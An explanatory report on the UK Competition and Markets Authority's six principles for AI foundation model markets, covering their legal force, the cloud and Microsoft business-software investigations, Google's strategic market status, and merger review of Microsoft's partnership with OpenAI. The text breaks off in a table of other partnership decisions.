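# The UK competition regulator's six principles for AI foundation model markets

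## What the six principles say and what legal force they have

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection authority. It reviews mergers, investigates markets that work badly, acts against firms that abuse a dominant position, and enforces much of the law against misleading or unfair treatment of consumers. In April 2024 it confirmed six principles for the markets in which companies build and sell AI foundation models: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability.

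A foundation model (FM in the CMA's papers) is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which launched its review of these markets, traces them back to two language models from 2018, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. Chatbots are the best-known use, but the same model may also write code, generate images or support a search engine.

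The CMA calls the whole sequence of stages, from a foundation model's inputs to its users, the value chain. The inputs are specialised chips and cloud computing (together, "compute"), data, skilled engineers and money. A developer turns these into a model and releases it, often through a large cloud company's marketplace. A deployer then builds the model into a product, such as an office suite or a bank's customer service. Some firms work at several stages, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains its own models and puts them into its own search engine. A young developer may have to rent its compute from a competitor.

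Competition authorities look for situations like that last one. They worry about market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable. They also worry that a firm with market power at one stage of the chain may use it to gain more at another.

### From seven principles to six

The review began with a government white paper, published in March 2023, that asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The CMA's six principles are separate from these five, though transparency and accountability appear in both lists.

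The CMA launched its review on 4 May 2023 and gave interested parties until 2 June to respond. The review covered three themes: competition in developing the models, their effect on competition in other markets such as search, and consumer protection. The CMA left out AI alignment, effects on jobs, copyright and data protection because it considered other bodies better placed to address them.

The CMA published an initial report on 18 September 2023 after hearing from more than 70 stakeholders. The accompanying announcement, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, listed seven principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said she hoped a collaborative approach would work but that the CMA was "ready to intervene where necessary".

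In a second round of talks, CMA staff met over 30 stakeholders about the proposals, held a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society, travelled to the United States to see developers and deployers, and spoke to about 20 more stakeholders in early 2024. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), published on 11 April, set out the final six principles and warned about large technology firms' control of inputs, of routes to customers and of partnerships with AI developers. The CMA had grown more concerned since the autumn. "When we started this work, we were curious," Cardell said in remarks released the same day as the paper. "Now, we have real concerns." The CMA published the feedback and its reasoning on 16 April in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024).

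The CMA went from seven principles to six by folding flexibility, which concerned the freedom to switch between models or use several at once, into choice, because it had come to think that both served the same objective. Second-hand accounts often get this change wrong. The law firm Mills & Reeve told its readers that the CMA had replaced flexibility with accountability, but accountability was already first on the September 2023 list. In February 2025 the consultancy Accenture still credited the CMA with seven principles in its foreword to a study of the final text.

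The CMA also widened the wording in 2024, usually to cover more people or kinds of product. The choice principle originally applied to businesses and now covers consumers too. The diversity principle originally covered business models, both open and closed, and now also covers types of foundation model. The accountability principle originally applied to outputs "provided to consumers", but the final headline drops that limit.

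### The final wording

The CMA published the finished text as a picture inside a PDF, which cannot have helped. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*, the February 2025 study with the mistaken foreword, reprints it in full in an annex. Each principle has a headline and three or more supporting clauses. The headlines are these:

| Principle | The CMA's headline (its exact words in quotation marks) | Stage of the value chain it mainly concerns | Legal idea behind it |
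|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Ongoing ready access to inputs" | Inputs: compute, data, expertise, funding | Foreclosure: weakening rivals by denying or worsening their access to inputs or customers |
| Diversity | "Sustained diversity of business models and model types" | Model development and release | Barriers to entry, and the loss of independent competitors through mergers |
| Choice | "Sufficient choice for businesses and consumers", leaving them free to decide how they use FMs | Release, deployment and use | Lock-in through switching costs, exclusive contracts or incompatible products |
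| Fair dealing | "No anti-competitive conduct" | Any stage at which a firm has market power | Abuse of a dominant position, and agreements that restrict competition |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers have "the right information about the risks and limitations of FMs" | From developer to deployer, and from deployer to user | The consumer-law ban on misleading statements and omissions |
| Accountability | "FM developers and deployers are accountable for FM outputs" | Every stage | A trader's responsibility for how it treats consumers |

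The third column shows only emphasis, since the CMA (2024) stated in its 29 April strategic update on AI that every principle applies across the whole value chain. The fourth column is an interpretation. The CMA did not assign a statute to each principle, so the pairings are based on the kind of harm each principle describes.

Most of the detail is in the supporting clauses. Under access, the first developers to succeed should not gain a lasting and disproportionate advantage from being early, from their scale or from feedback loops, in which a model's users generate the data that improves it. Diversity covers general and specialised models, as well as open-source models (which others can download and modify) and closed ones. Choice includes building a model in-house, finding a partner, or paying to use someone else's model through an API, which lets one firm's software use another's. Customers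 should also be able to switch to another provider and take their data with them.

The fair dealing principle covers tying (requiring customers to take one product in order to get another), bundling (selling products as a package) and self-preferencing (favouring one's own products on a platform one controls). The CMA objects to these practices only where they are anti-competitive, which matters because many bundles are harmless or even useful. Under the transparency principle, developers should inform deployers, and deployers should inform users, including by telling them clearly that they are using an FM-based service. The accountability principle makes each firm responsible for the part of the chain it controls.

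The access, diversity and choice principles all contain the same clause, "Powerful partnerships and integrated firms do not reduce others' ability to compete", and fair dealing has a close variant. Four of the six principles therefore express the same concern about the same few companies. The CMA mostly had those companies in mind, rather than the AI industry in general.

The six principles share a format, but they do not all describe the same kind of thing. Transparency and accountability describe things a firm can do right away, such as writing better documentation for its customers. Diversity describes the state of a market, and since no single company can sustain "a range of business models", it is hard to see how one would comply.

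The CMA partly answers this by treating the principles as a set. It regards diversity and choice as intrinsically linked, because customers need different models to choose from and benefit little from that variety if they cannot switch. Diversity also depends on access, since new developers need compute and data before they can add to the variety. On the consumer side, accountability depends on transparency, because a deployer cannot warn users about a model's weaknesses if the developer has not disclosed them. The CMA also links the competition and consumer principles. It expects developers that face real competition to work harder on accuracy and safety, and it expects choice to work only when customers know what they are choosing.

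This is all sensible economics, but it makes the principles harder to use as tests of an individual firm, because a shortfall in one principle can always be caused by a shortfall in another.

### Legal force

None of the six principles is law. In its update paper, the CMA urges firms "to align their business practices with the principles", but it sets no deadline or reporting duty, and the principles themselves carry no penalty for companies that ignore them.

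The principles have some indirect weight. In September 2023 the CMA announced that they would inform its approach to AI, including under digital-market powers then before Parliament. The technical report also describes, for each principle, the behaviour that would concern the agency. Under access, for instance, the CMA would worry if firms restricted critical inputs to shield themselves from competition. A company's lawyers would probably find these passages more useful than the principles, because they give some idea of where an investigation might start.

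To bind anyone, though, the CMA has to use a power that Parliament gave it and meet the test in the statute:

- Under the Competition Act 1998 it can fine firms for anti-competitive agreements or for abusing a dominant position.
- Merger control lets it block, unwind or attach conditions to a deal that meets the legal threshold for review and substantially lessens competition.
- In a market investigation it can examine a whole market and impose remedies even on firms that have broken no rule.
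- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) allows it to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity and then impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that firm.
- The same Act lets it decide for itself, without going to court first, that a firm has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

How much these powers add depends on the principle. Fair dealing largely restates existing prohibitions, so a dominant firm that breaches it may well be breaking the law. Transparency and accountability also overlap with existing duties, and the CMA reminded developers and deployers that UK consumer law applies to firms throughout AI supply chains.

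The diversity principle, by contrast, has very little legal backing. The French developer Mistral released its first models openly in 2023 and put its newest ones under paid commercial licences in 2024. The CMA noted the change and treats a general move away from open models as a risk, but no UK statute obliges a developer to keep its models open. The CMA also conceded in the update paper that some partnerships might be problematic and still fall outside the merger rules.

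### How firms and other authorities received them

The CMA reported strong support in its consultation for using principles to guide the market, and said almost all stakeholders thought the proposals covered the key inputs and uncertainties. Because compliance is voluntary, expressing support committed stakeholders to little, and the CMA did not publish a count of who held which view. The complaints are more informative. Some stakeholders could not tell which principles applied at which level of the supply chain, or which covered dealings between businesses and which covered dealings with consumers. Others wanted to know how the principles related to the powers in the coming legislation. Several found terms unclear, including "open", "closed" and "interoperability" (the ability of different products to work together).

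Nobody asked the CMA to revise the fair dealing principle. Interoperability was more contentious, because some stakeholders doubted that it made technical sense for base models built on different architectures and data. The CMA also heard a warning against letting the largest firms write the technical standards. It acknowledged the difficulty but kept interoperable services in the final wording of the choice principle.

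Stakeholders also disagreed about transparency. Some thought companies should tell consumers whenever they are dealing with AI, while others saw little point in repeating the notice to someone who had knowingly signed up for an AI product. On accountability, stakeholders recognised what the CMA calls the "many hands" problem, in which several firms contribute to one output and each can blame another when it goes wrong. The final principle makes firms answerable for what they control. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the difficult cases, because control is often shared. In a typical API arrangement, the developer knows how it trained the model, while the deployer knows what customers are using it for.

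On 23 July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. It contained three principles (fair dealing, interoperability and choice) and listed concerns about inputs, market power and partnerships that were very close to the CMA's own. The four authorities kept their separate laws and their independence to decide cases, so the statement, like the CMA's principles, bound no company. Still, within about three months, American and European enforcers had backed much of the CMA's analysis.

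The best evidence on whether ordinary firms can use the principles comes from Open Loop, Meta's policy-testing programme, so it needs careful handling. Meta designed the study and Accenture helped carry it out. They recruited 14 UK organisations, including public bodies and companies in banking, health, insurance and media. Most of the 14 adapt or deploy models that others have built. Each organisation completed a 20-question survey in September or October 2024, and researchers followed up with hour-long interviews. The study also included meetings with outside experts and a round table in London that CMA officials attended.

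Meta had a stake in the results. The CMA had named it, along with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, as one of the large firms whose reach across the value chain caused concern. Meta was also a leading publisher of open models, and one of the study's recommendations is that the CMA encourage businesses to adopt open-source models. Participants rated open models well above closed ones for transparency and accountability, at 4.4 against 3.2 on a five-point scale. These ratings may fairly reflect their experience, but Meta's interest makes this the finding to treat with the most caution. Open Loop also warns that 14 organisations reporting on their own practices cannot represent the industry, and that it collected their responses only a few months after the final text appeared.

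According to the study's summary, fewer than half of the participants knew of the principles. But in the detailed results, 43% were "somewhat familiar" with them, 21% were generally familiar and 36% had little or no knowledge, which would mean that nine of the 14 knew at least something about them. None claimed to know them well. Awareness among British businesses at large was presumably lower, since the participants had agreed to take part in a study of AI competition policy.

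The findings on practical use are more persuasive, partly because they match what the CMA had already heard in its consultation. Most participants found most of the principles clear, but harder to act on. Only 14% (two organisations) thought a business could align its practices with the access principle, and 28% thought so for fair dealing. Participants were unsure who was supposed to provide access and how much transparency would be enough. Many also conflated diversity and choice, and Open Loop suggested renaming choice to emphasise interoperability.

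The low scores for access and fair dealing are less damning than they look, because those two principles most affect firms that control something other companies need, and few of the 14 did. A council or an insurer that buys its AI from a cloud provider, for example, has no scarce chips to withhold. It can reasonably want to know whether the CMA will hold the principles against it in an enforcement case, and participants asked for clarity on this. They also asked for firmer enforcement, particularly on transparency and interoperability, though many expected compliance costs to fall hardest on small companies.

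## How the principles apply to firms that control AI inputs and routes to customers

In its April 2024 update paper, the CMA warned about risks from firms' control of AI inputs and routes to customers, and from partnerships with AI labs. It has pursued the risks from control mainly through a market investigation and its new digital-market powers, while partnerships are mainly a matter for merger law.

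### Restricting rivals' inputs

The CMA gave two possible motives for a cloud company to refuse to sell compute to a lab willing to pay for it. The company might want to stop the lab from building a model that competes with its own or a partner's. Or it might want to protect an older business, since a lab without compute cannot build a product that would replace the company's search engine or office software. The second motive matters because the firms with the most compute also earn a great deal from markets that AI could disrupt.

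In 2024 compute was the clearest example of an input that a few firms could restrict. Most developers rented it from large cloud providers, only a handful of firms could rely on their own, and advanced chips were scarce. The argument is weaker for expertise. The CMA cited reports that OpenAI had offered researchers up to $10 million a year, but competition for scarce workers normally raises pay, and it is hard to say at what salary a firm's offers begin to conflict with the access principle. If a firm does succeed in restricting rivals' access to an input, it also harms diversity, another of the six principles.

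To decide whether a restriction is a real danger, competition authorities ask whether the firm can shut a rival out, whether it has an incentive to do so, and how that would affect competition. For example, a cloud company might rent computing power to a lab whose model competes with the company's own, and consider refusing to renew the contract.

- **Ability.** The refusal hurts the lab only if it can't get comparable compute elsewhere on similar terms. If two other clouds have spare chips, the lab moves and the cloud company has simply lost a customer.
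- **Incentive.** Refusing costs the cloud company the £100m of profit it makes from the lab. The lab's customers would bring it £500m of profit if all of them switched to its own model. If a share *s* of them switches, it gains *s* × £500m, so refusal pays only if *s* is above 20%. At 30% it comes out £50m ahead, and at 10% it is £50m worse off.
- **Effect.** The refusal must harm competition, which means leaving customers with higher prices, worse products or less innovation. Harm to the lab alone isn't enough. If several equally good models remain, customers may hardly notice.

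The 20% threshold depends on the assumptions. If the cloud company also counts profits from later years and values the customers at £1bn, the threshold falls to 10%. The company could also keep supplying the lab but charge more, which would lose it less profit than refusing and be harder for a regulator to spot. But each good alternative model makes refusal less attractive, because the lab's customers can go to a third company instead. So the case for worrying about inputs depends partly on how many good models there are.

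### The cloud investigation

The CMA has applied this kind of test to a cloud company, although the input was ordinary business software. Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023, before the principles were final. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded on 31 July that competition was not working well.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had up to 40% of UK spending on cloud services, with Google a distant third. Customers found it hard to switch providers or use two clouds at once, partly because of technical differences and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. The investigation also found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google much more for some of its key software than customers of its own cloud, Azure. This made Microsoft software more expensive to run on their clouds.

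According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft had the ability and incentive to foreclose its cloud rivals, and that its licensing had harmed competition. The CMA called this partial foreclosure because Microsoft still supplied its rivals, but on worse terms. This matches the price rise in the invented example, with Windows Server and databases in place of chips.

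Instead of imposing remedies itself, the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. The CMA's board took until March 2026 to respond, and then chose a softer route for cloud. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) listed changes that the two companies had agreed to make for UK customers after talks with the agency:

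| Subject | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer when switching provider | Window extended from 90 to 180 days | Window extended from 60 to 180 days |
| Data transfer while using several clouds | At cost, as a contractual right | At cost, as a contractual right, now including its premium network |
| Direct links to other clouds' data centres | To Google and then Microsoft, with a free tier | To AWS by summer 2026 and Google by early 2027 |
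| Requests for technical compatibility | Existing process | New process for rival clouds and software firms |

Both companies also let customers use the free window when they move a single service, and both adopted common standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds.

Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* described the commitments as non-binding. The CMA cannot enforce them, though customers whose contracts include the new terms can. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, said in IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework "will not provide real impact". Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon, so it had reason to want something stronger, but the CMA also said that the effectiveness of the changes remained to be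 seen. The CMA reviewed progress in October 2026 and concluded that further actions could be taken, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two technical obstacles: the systems that control who can log in to what, and Kubernetes, a tool for running applications across many machines.

The changes make it cheaper for an AI lab to leave a compute provider, which should help it bargain, but they don't oblige anyone to supply it with chips. They also didn't change Microsoft's licensing, the practice the CMA had analysed as foreclosure. The CMA saw no material progress on licensing, which was one of its reasons for opening a strategic market status (SMS) investigation into Microsoft's business software.

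### Steering customers

The downstream risk comes from firms that control products people already use, such as operating systems, search engines and office suites. Such a firm can install its own model in advance, display it most prominently, let it read files that rival assistants can't reach, or include it at no extra charge. The CMA accepted that this integration can be efficient and useful. An assistant inside a spreadsheet, for example, saves the user from copying data into another program. But the CMA was concerned that customers would end up with a worse model because it was already in the products they used, contrary to the choice principle, or because the firm had used anti-competitive tying or bundling, contrary to the fair dealing principle.

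Steering can also reinforce itself. Workers use the assistant in their office suite because it is there, and they accept, correct or ignore its suggestions. The developer uses these responses to improve the assistant, which attracts more use. A rival with a better model but few users can't collect the same information. The CMA described a longer version of this feedback loop, in which a firm gets exclusive access to a leading model, uses it to strengthen a service that generates rich data, and then uses the data to build the next model.

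A market tips when advantages like these become so large that nearly all customers go to one provider, or to a very small number. After that, a company with better technology may be unable to win customers. The CMA thought tipping most likely where more data keeps improving the product, where the product adapts closely to each user, or where it becomes more useful as others join (a network effect). Feedback loops don't always tip a market. If the millionth correction improves a model far less than the thousandth, a smaller rival can catch up. And if customers are happy to use several models at once, the whole market need not go to one provider.

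### Strategic market status and Google search

The CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) without finding that it has broken the law, which is meant to let the regulator act earlier than it could in an ordinary abuse case. It must show that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK, holds a position of strategic significance in that activity, and has turnover above £1bn in the UK or £25bn worldwide. The CMA has nine months to decide and must look at least five years ahead.

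Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can impose conduct requirements on it. According to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), it can do this to prevent future harm, without evidence of past or present harm, though each requirement must be effective and proportionate. The Act allows three objectives for these requirements: fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency. Three of the CMA's six AI principles have nearly the same names, so a version of them can become legally binding on a designated firm. Fair dealing requirements could also cover access, but diversity has no obvious equivalent among the objectives. The CMA can also make pro-competition interventions after a separate investigation into an adverse effect on competition.

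Google was the first test of the regime in AI. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* records that in October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising, and separately designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search. It doesn't cover Google's Gemini assistant, so the regime applies when a user puts a question to AI Mode but not when they put the same question to Gemini. The CMA said it would keep Gemini's exclusion under review.

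In January 2026 the CMA proposed a conduct requirement for Google on its use of publishers' content. Google collects web pages for its AI summaries and ordinary search together, so a newspaper that wanted to stay out of the summaries risked disappearing from the search results too. Under the proposal, publishers could refuse to let Google use their content in AI features while remaining in ordinary search, and Google would have to attribute the content it did use. Here the powerful firm is taking data from suppliers who can't realistically refuse, whereas the usual input problem is a powerful firm withholding data from a rival.

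The same proposals would make choice screens, which ask users to pick a search provider, compulsory on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser. The CMA had raised the possibility of listing AI assistants on such screens in its June 2025 roadmap for Google. A list of only traditional search engines does little for ChatGPT or Claude, which may be the products most likely to take users away from Google.

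### Microsoft and Copilot

The Microsoft case fits the downstream risk more closely than any other. The CMA opened it on 14 May 2026 and looked at five kinds of product: office software, the Windows PC operating system, server operating systems, databases, and security software. It proposed to treat them as one activity because organisations use them together. Between 20 and 30 million people in UK organisations used Microsoft's office software in its 2025 financial year. The CMA counted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as part of that software where it works inside programs such as Word and Excel or through the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It said it would look into how far the case should cover other Copilot products.

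The CMA was concerned that Microsoft might use its position in business software to gain ground in cloud services, which is the licensing problem again. It was also concerned that Microsoft might design its products so that rivals' software works less well with them, bundle new tools, including AI ones, into packages that customers already buy, and use defaults and prompts to steer users. The concern about defaults applies the feedback loop described in 2024 to a named product. The CMA noted that AI features that learn from use become more valuable the longer people use them, so an early default could have lasting effects.

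On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, attributing the company's strength to the barriers customers face when switching. It was more tentative about AI. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA wanted to investigate further whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other providers compete with Copilot on equal terms.

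Microsoft disagreed with the proposal. A spokesperson said, "All our products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable" (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). In its formal response, the company argued that the scope was too broad and that commercial success was not evidence of entrenched power. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, supported designation, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the UK public sector around £60 million a year. Google's support should carry somewhat less weight because it sells a rival cloud and office suite.

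Microsoft's point about openness is fair, but a rival assistant that works well alongside Word may still struggle to sell if the customer already has Copilot at no extra charge. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) drew the CMA's attention to the range of Microsoft licences that include free access to Copilot Chat. Free software also benefits the people who get it, so the CMA would have to show that bundling keeps out products customers would otherwise prefer. There is some evidence that it does not. In March the CMA listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's workplace products beside Copilot as already becoming commonplace.

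The nearest precedent is the case of Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting and chat program. In 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price and to make rival programs work better with those suites. Microsoft voluntarily extended the commitments to the UK, but the CMA can't enforce them. The CMA could use a conduct requirement to impose similar, enforceable terms on Copilot.

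The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) confirms that the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft. Designation alone would not force Microsoft to change anything, because the CMA would still have to consult on each requirement before imposing it.

### Are these markets tipping?

Much of the CMA's concern rests on a prediction that a few large firms will control foundation models. No single company controlled them by December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had frontier models. Of the three, only Google also owned a major cloud platform, a search engine and a mobile operating system. Three is still a small number of firms for such an important product, and all of them need enormous amounts of compute.

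Models that anyone can download can limit what the leaders charge, provided they are good enough. In its April 2024 technical report, the CMA cited a Stanford University count of models released since the previous September, in which 52 were open-source and 21 were closed or limited. In the invented example, customers who lose access to one lab's model may be able to switch to an open one, so the cloud company captures fewer of them. But the count is more than two years old and doesn't measure quality. Some of the open models also came from companies the CMA was already worried about, such as Google, which released the Gemma models.

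Economists disagree about how these markets will develop. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among today's developers but see forces pushing towards concentration. Training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the largest seller can spread its costs over the most users. A general model can also serve many markets at once. On this view, present competition depends partly on investors' willingness to fund several very expensive efforts, and it may not last if they stop.

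Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the market will tip to a single model. He studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. New models gained users quickly, some of them brought in new demand instead of taking it from rivals, and many applications used several models at once. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching. An office worker whose employer pays for Microsoft 365 may never compare two models, so evidence from software developers is a weak guide to what that worker would do.

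The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates model development from distribution. Several developers are at the frontier and some customers use more than one model at a time, which is good evidence that no firm yet controls model development. It is much weaker evidence about who controls the chips needed to run a model for millions of people, or whose assistant appears when those people open a document. Copilot, for example, can have an advantage in Word without being the best model. The CMA's choice of cases is therefore sensible, since both the Google and Microsoft investigations concern routes to customers. The case for intervening in model development looks weaker.

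## Partnerships between AI labs and large technology firms under merger law

A company that controls computing power or office software can invest in a lab that has the best model instead of building one itself. In April 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. The third risk it identified was that such deals could extend a large firm's market power from one stage of the value chain to another.

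The count covers very different arrangements, from multi-billion-dollar investments to agreements to distribute a model through a cloud marketplace, and the CMA did not suggest that most of them were harmful. It accepted that a partnership may be essential to an independent lab, which gets money, scarce chips and a quicker route to customers. Its worry was that a large firm might use a partnership to neutralise a company that could one day replace it, even while nobody could be sure that the threat was real. Four factors would make the CMA more concerned:

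- Either partner already has power over an input that model development needs, such as compute.
- The models are highly capable and have significant potential.
- Either partner already has power in markets where the models are, or could be, used.
- Either partner gains influence over how the other develops or deploys models, particularly if they exchange information and their incentives start to align.

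Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fits all four factors. These factors only help the CMA decide which partnerships to examine. It needs merger law to act, and it suspected that companies had structured some of their deals to fall outside that law.

### What counts as a merger

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can examine a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". This means that two businesses must come under common ownership or control, and the deal must pass a test of its size or importance in the UK. If the deal has already been completed, the CMA must also act within four months of completion or of the main facts becoming public, whichever is later.

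The law recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can affect another's policy, for instance by vetoing some of its plans. A company with de facto control can determine that policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest has control in law as well, usually through a majority of the votes. "Policy" here means how the business behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. Moving up from one level to the next counts as a new merger, and the OpenAI case depended on that rule.

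Material influence is a low bar by international standards, as many other countries require "decisive influence". According to Willkie's *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026), a stake of 25% or more generally meets it, and a smaller stake may do so when combined with, for example, a board seat. Contracts can also give a partner influence over a lab, and the law firm Weil saw the AI cases as the CMA's chance to work out when this happens. The CMA looks at commitments to buy compute, distribution agreements and the prospect of future collaboration. It then assesses whether the lab has become so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence or control its commercial policy.

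The deal must also pass one of three tests, which Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* calls the turnover, share-of-supply and hybrid tests:

- **Turnover.** The target's UK turnover exceeds £100m. Until January 2025 the figure was £70m.
- **Share of supply.** The two companies overlap in something they sell or buy, and the deal gives them a combined UK share of at least 25%.
- **Hybrid.** One company has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350m of UK turnover, and the other has some link to the UK. They need not overlap.

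Lawyers who advise merging companies dislike how much discretion this gives the CMA. In *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026), Latham & Watkins complained that the CMA had been able to intervene where companies may legitimately have expected to fall outside its jurisdiction.

The CMA considers whether a deal may substantially lessen competition only after the deal meets this test. If the CMA finds a realistic prospect of that in its initial review (Phase 1), it can refer the deal for an in-depth investigation (Phase 2).

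The turnover and share-of-supply tests for merger review are poorly suited to AI labs. A large company can buy influence over a lab most cheaply when the lab is young, and a young lab has little turnover and few users. By the time the lab is big enough to meet the tests, the four-month deadline for referring the deal to an in-depth investigation may have long passed.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA's decision of 5 March 2025, describes the partnership's history. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024, for a total of more than $13 billion. It became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute and gained an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and a share of the revenue from it. Microsoft never had a director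 on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, although it had the right to appoint one until 2023.

In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, since AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft briefed the CMA on the latest agreement. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new terms hadn't changed this. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had held this influence. But the time limit for reviewing the 2019 acquisition of influence had run out, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

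In November 2023 it looked as though Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI. On 17 November OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him. On 21 November OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced. A partner that could reverse the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive might well control the company. On 8 December the CMA asked for comments on the partnership.

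After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing it. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the board and influenced the choice of new directors only through Altman. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have got the job back without Microsoft's job offers. But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition for his return, and Microsoft's offers worked only because those people were willing to leave. Microsoft therefore had a lot of influence in the crisis but could not decide OpenAI's policy.

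The CMA then looked at three possible sources of day-to-day control.

Microsoft had few formal rights beyond the usual investor protections. In practice, it had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence". But this influence was weakening. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the non-profit's board in December 2023 and gave up the seat in July 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks.

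Compute seems to have been the hardest issue for the CMA to decide. OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft, and its needs were growing fast. The CMA found that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. A lab that can't get chips elsewhere may need its supplier's approval to train a model or launch a product, which brings the supplier close to setting the lab's policy.

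In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement. Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, so the CMA still found that it had "a high degree of influence" through compute. But the CMA said the change had weighed particularly in its overall conclusion, since a lab with other suppliers is harder to influence. It did not say whether it would have found de facto control under the old terms.

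Microsoft's intellectual property licence and contractual rights gave it some influence over how OpenAI sold its technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple that Microsoft seems to have been content with, and launched a business version of ChatGPT that, by Microsoft's own account, targeted Microsoft's existing customers.

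OpenAI's account of its relationship with Microsoft changed during the case. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI had a motive to complain, because it was planning a corporate restructuring in which Microsoft had interests to protect. The CMA found support for some of OpenAI's later claims in the companies' documents, but it removed many of the details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

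The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not determine it. It therefore found no change of control and no relevant merger situation. The CMA did not consider the turnover and share-of-supply tests or the partnership's effect on competition, and it stated that its finding "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

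Press reports that the CMA "cleared" Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI were wrong in law, and the concerns that prompted the case remained open. One was that Microsoft might foreclose rivals in cloud computing and office software by restricting their access to OpenAI's models. Another was that the two companies might compete less in models and chatbots. The decision covers the partnership only "in its current form", so the CMA could look again if Microsoft's control increased.

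### The other four deals

| Deal | CMA's decision | Control | Turnover or share of supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Failed: no material influence | Not decisive | Outside merger control |
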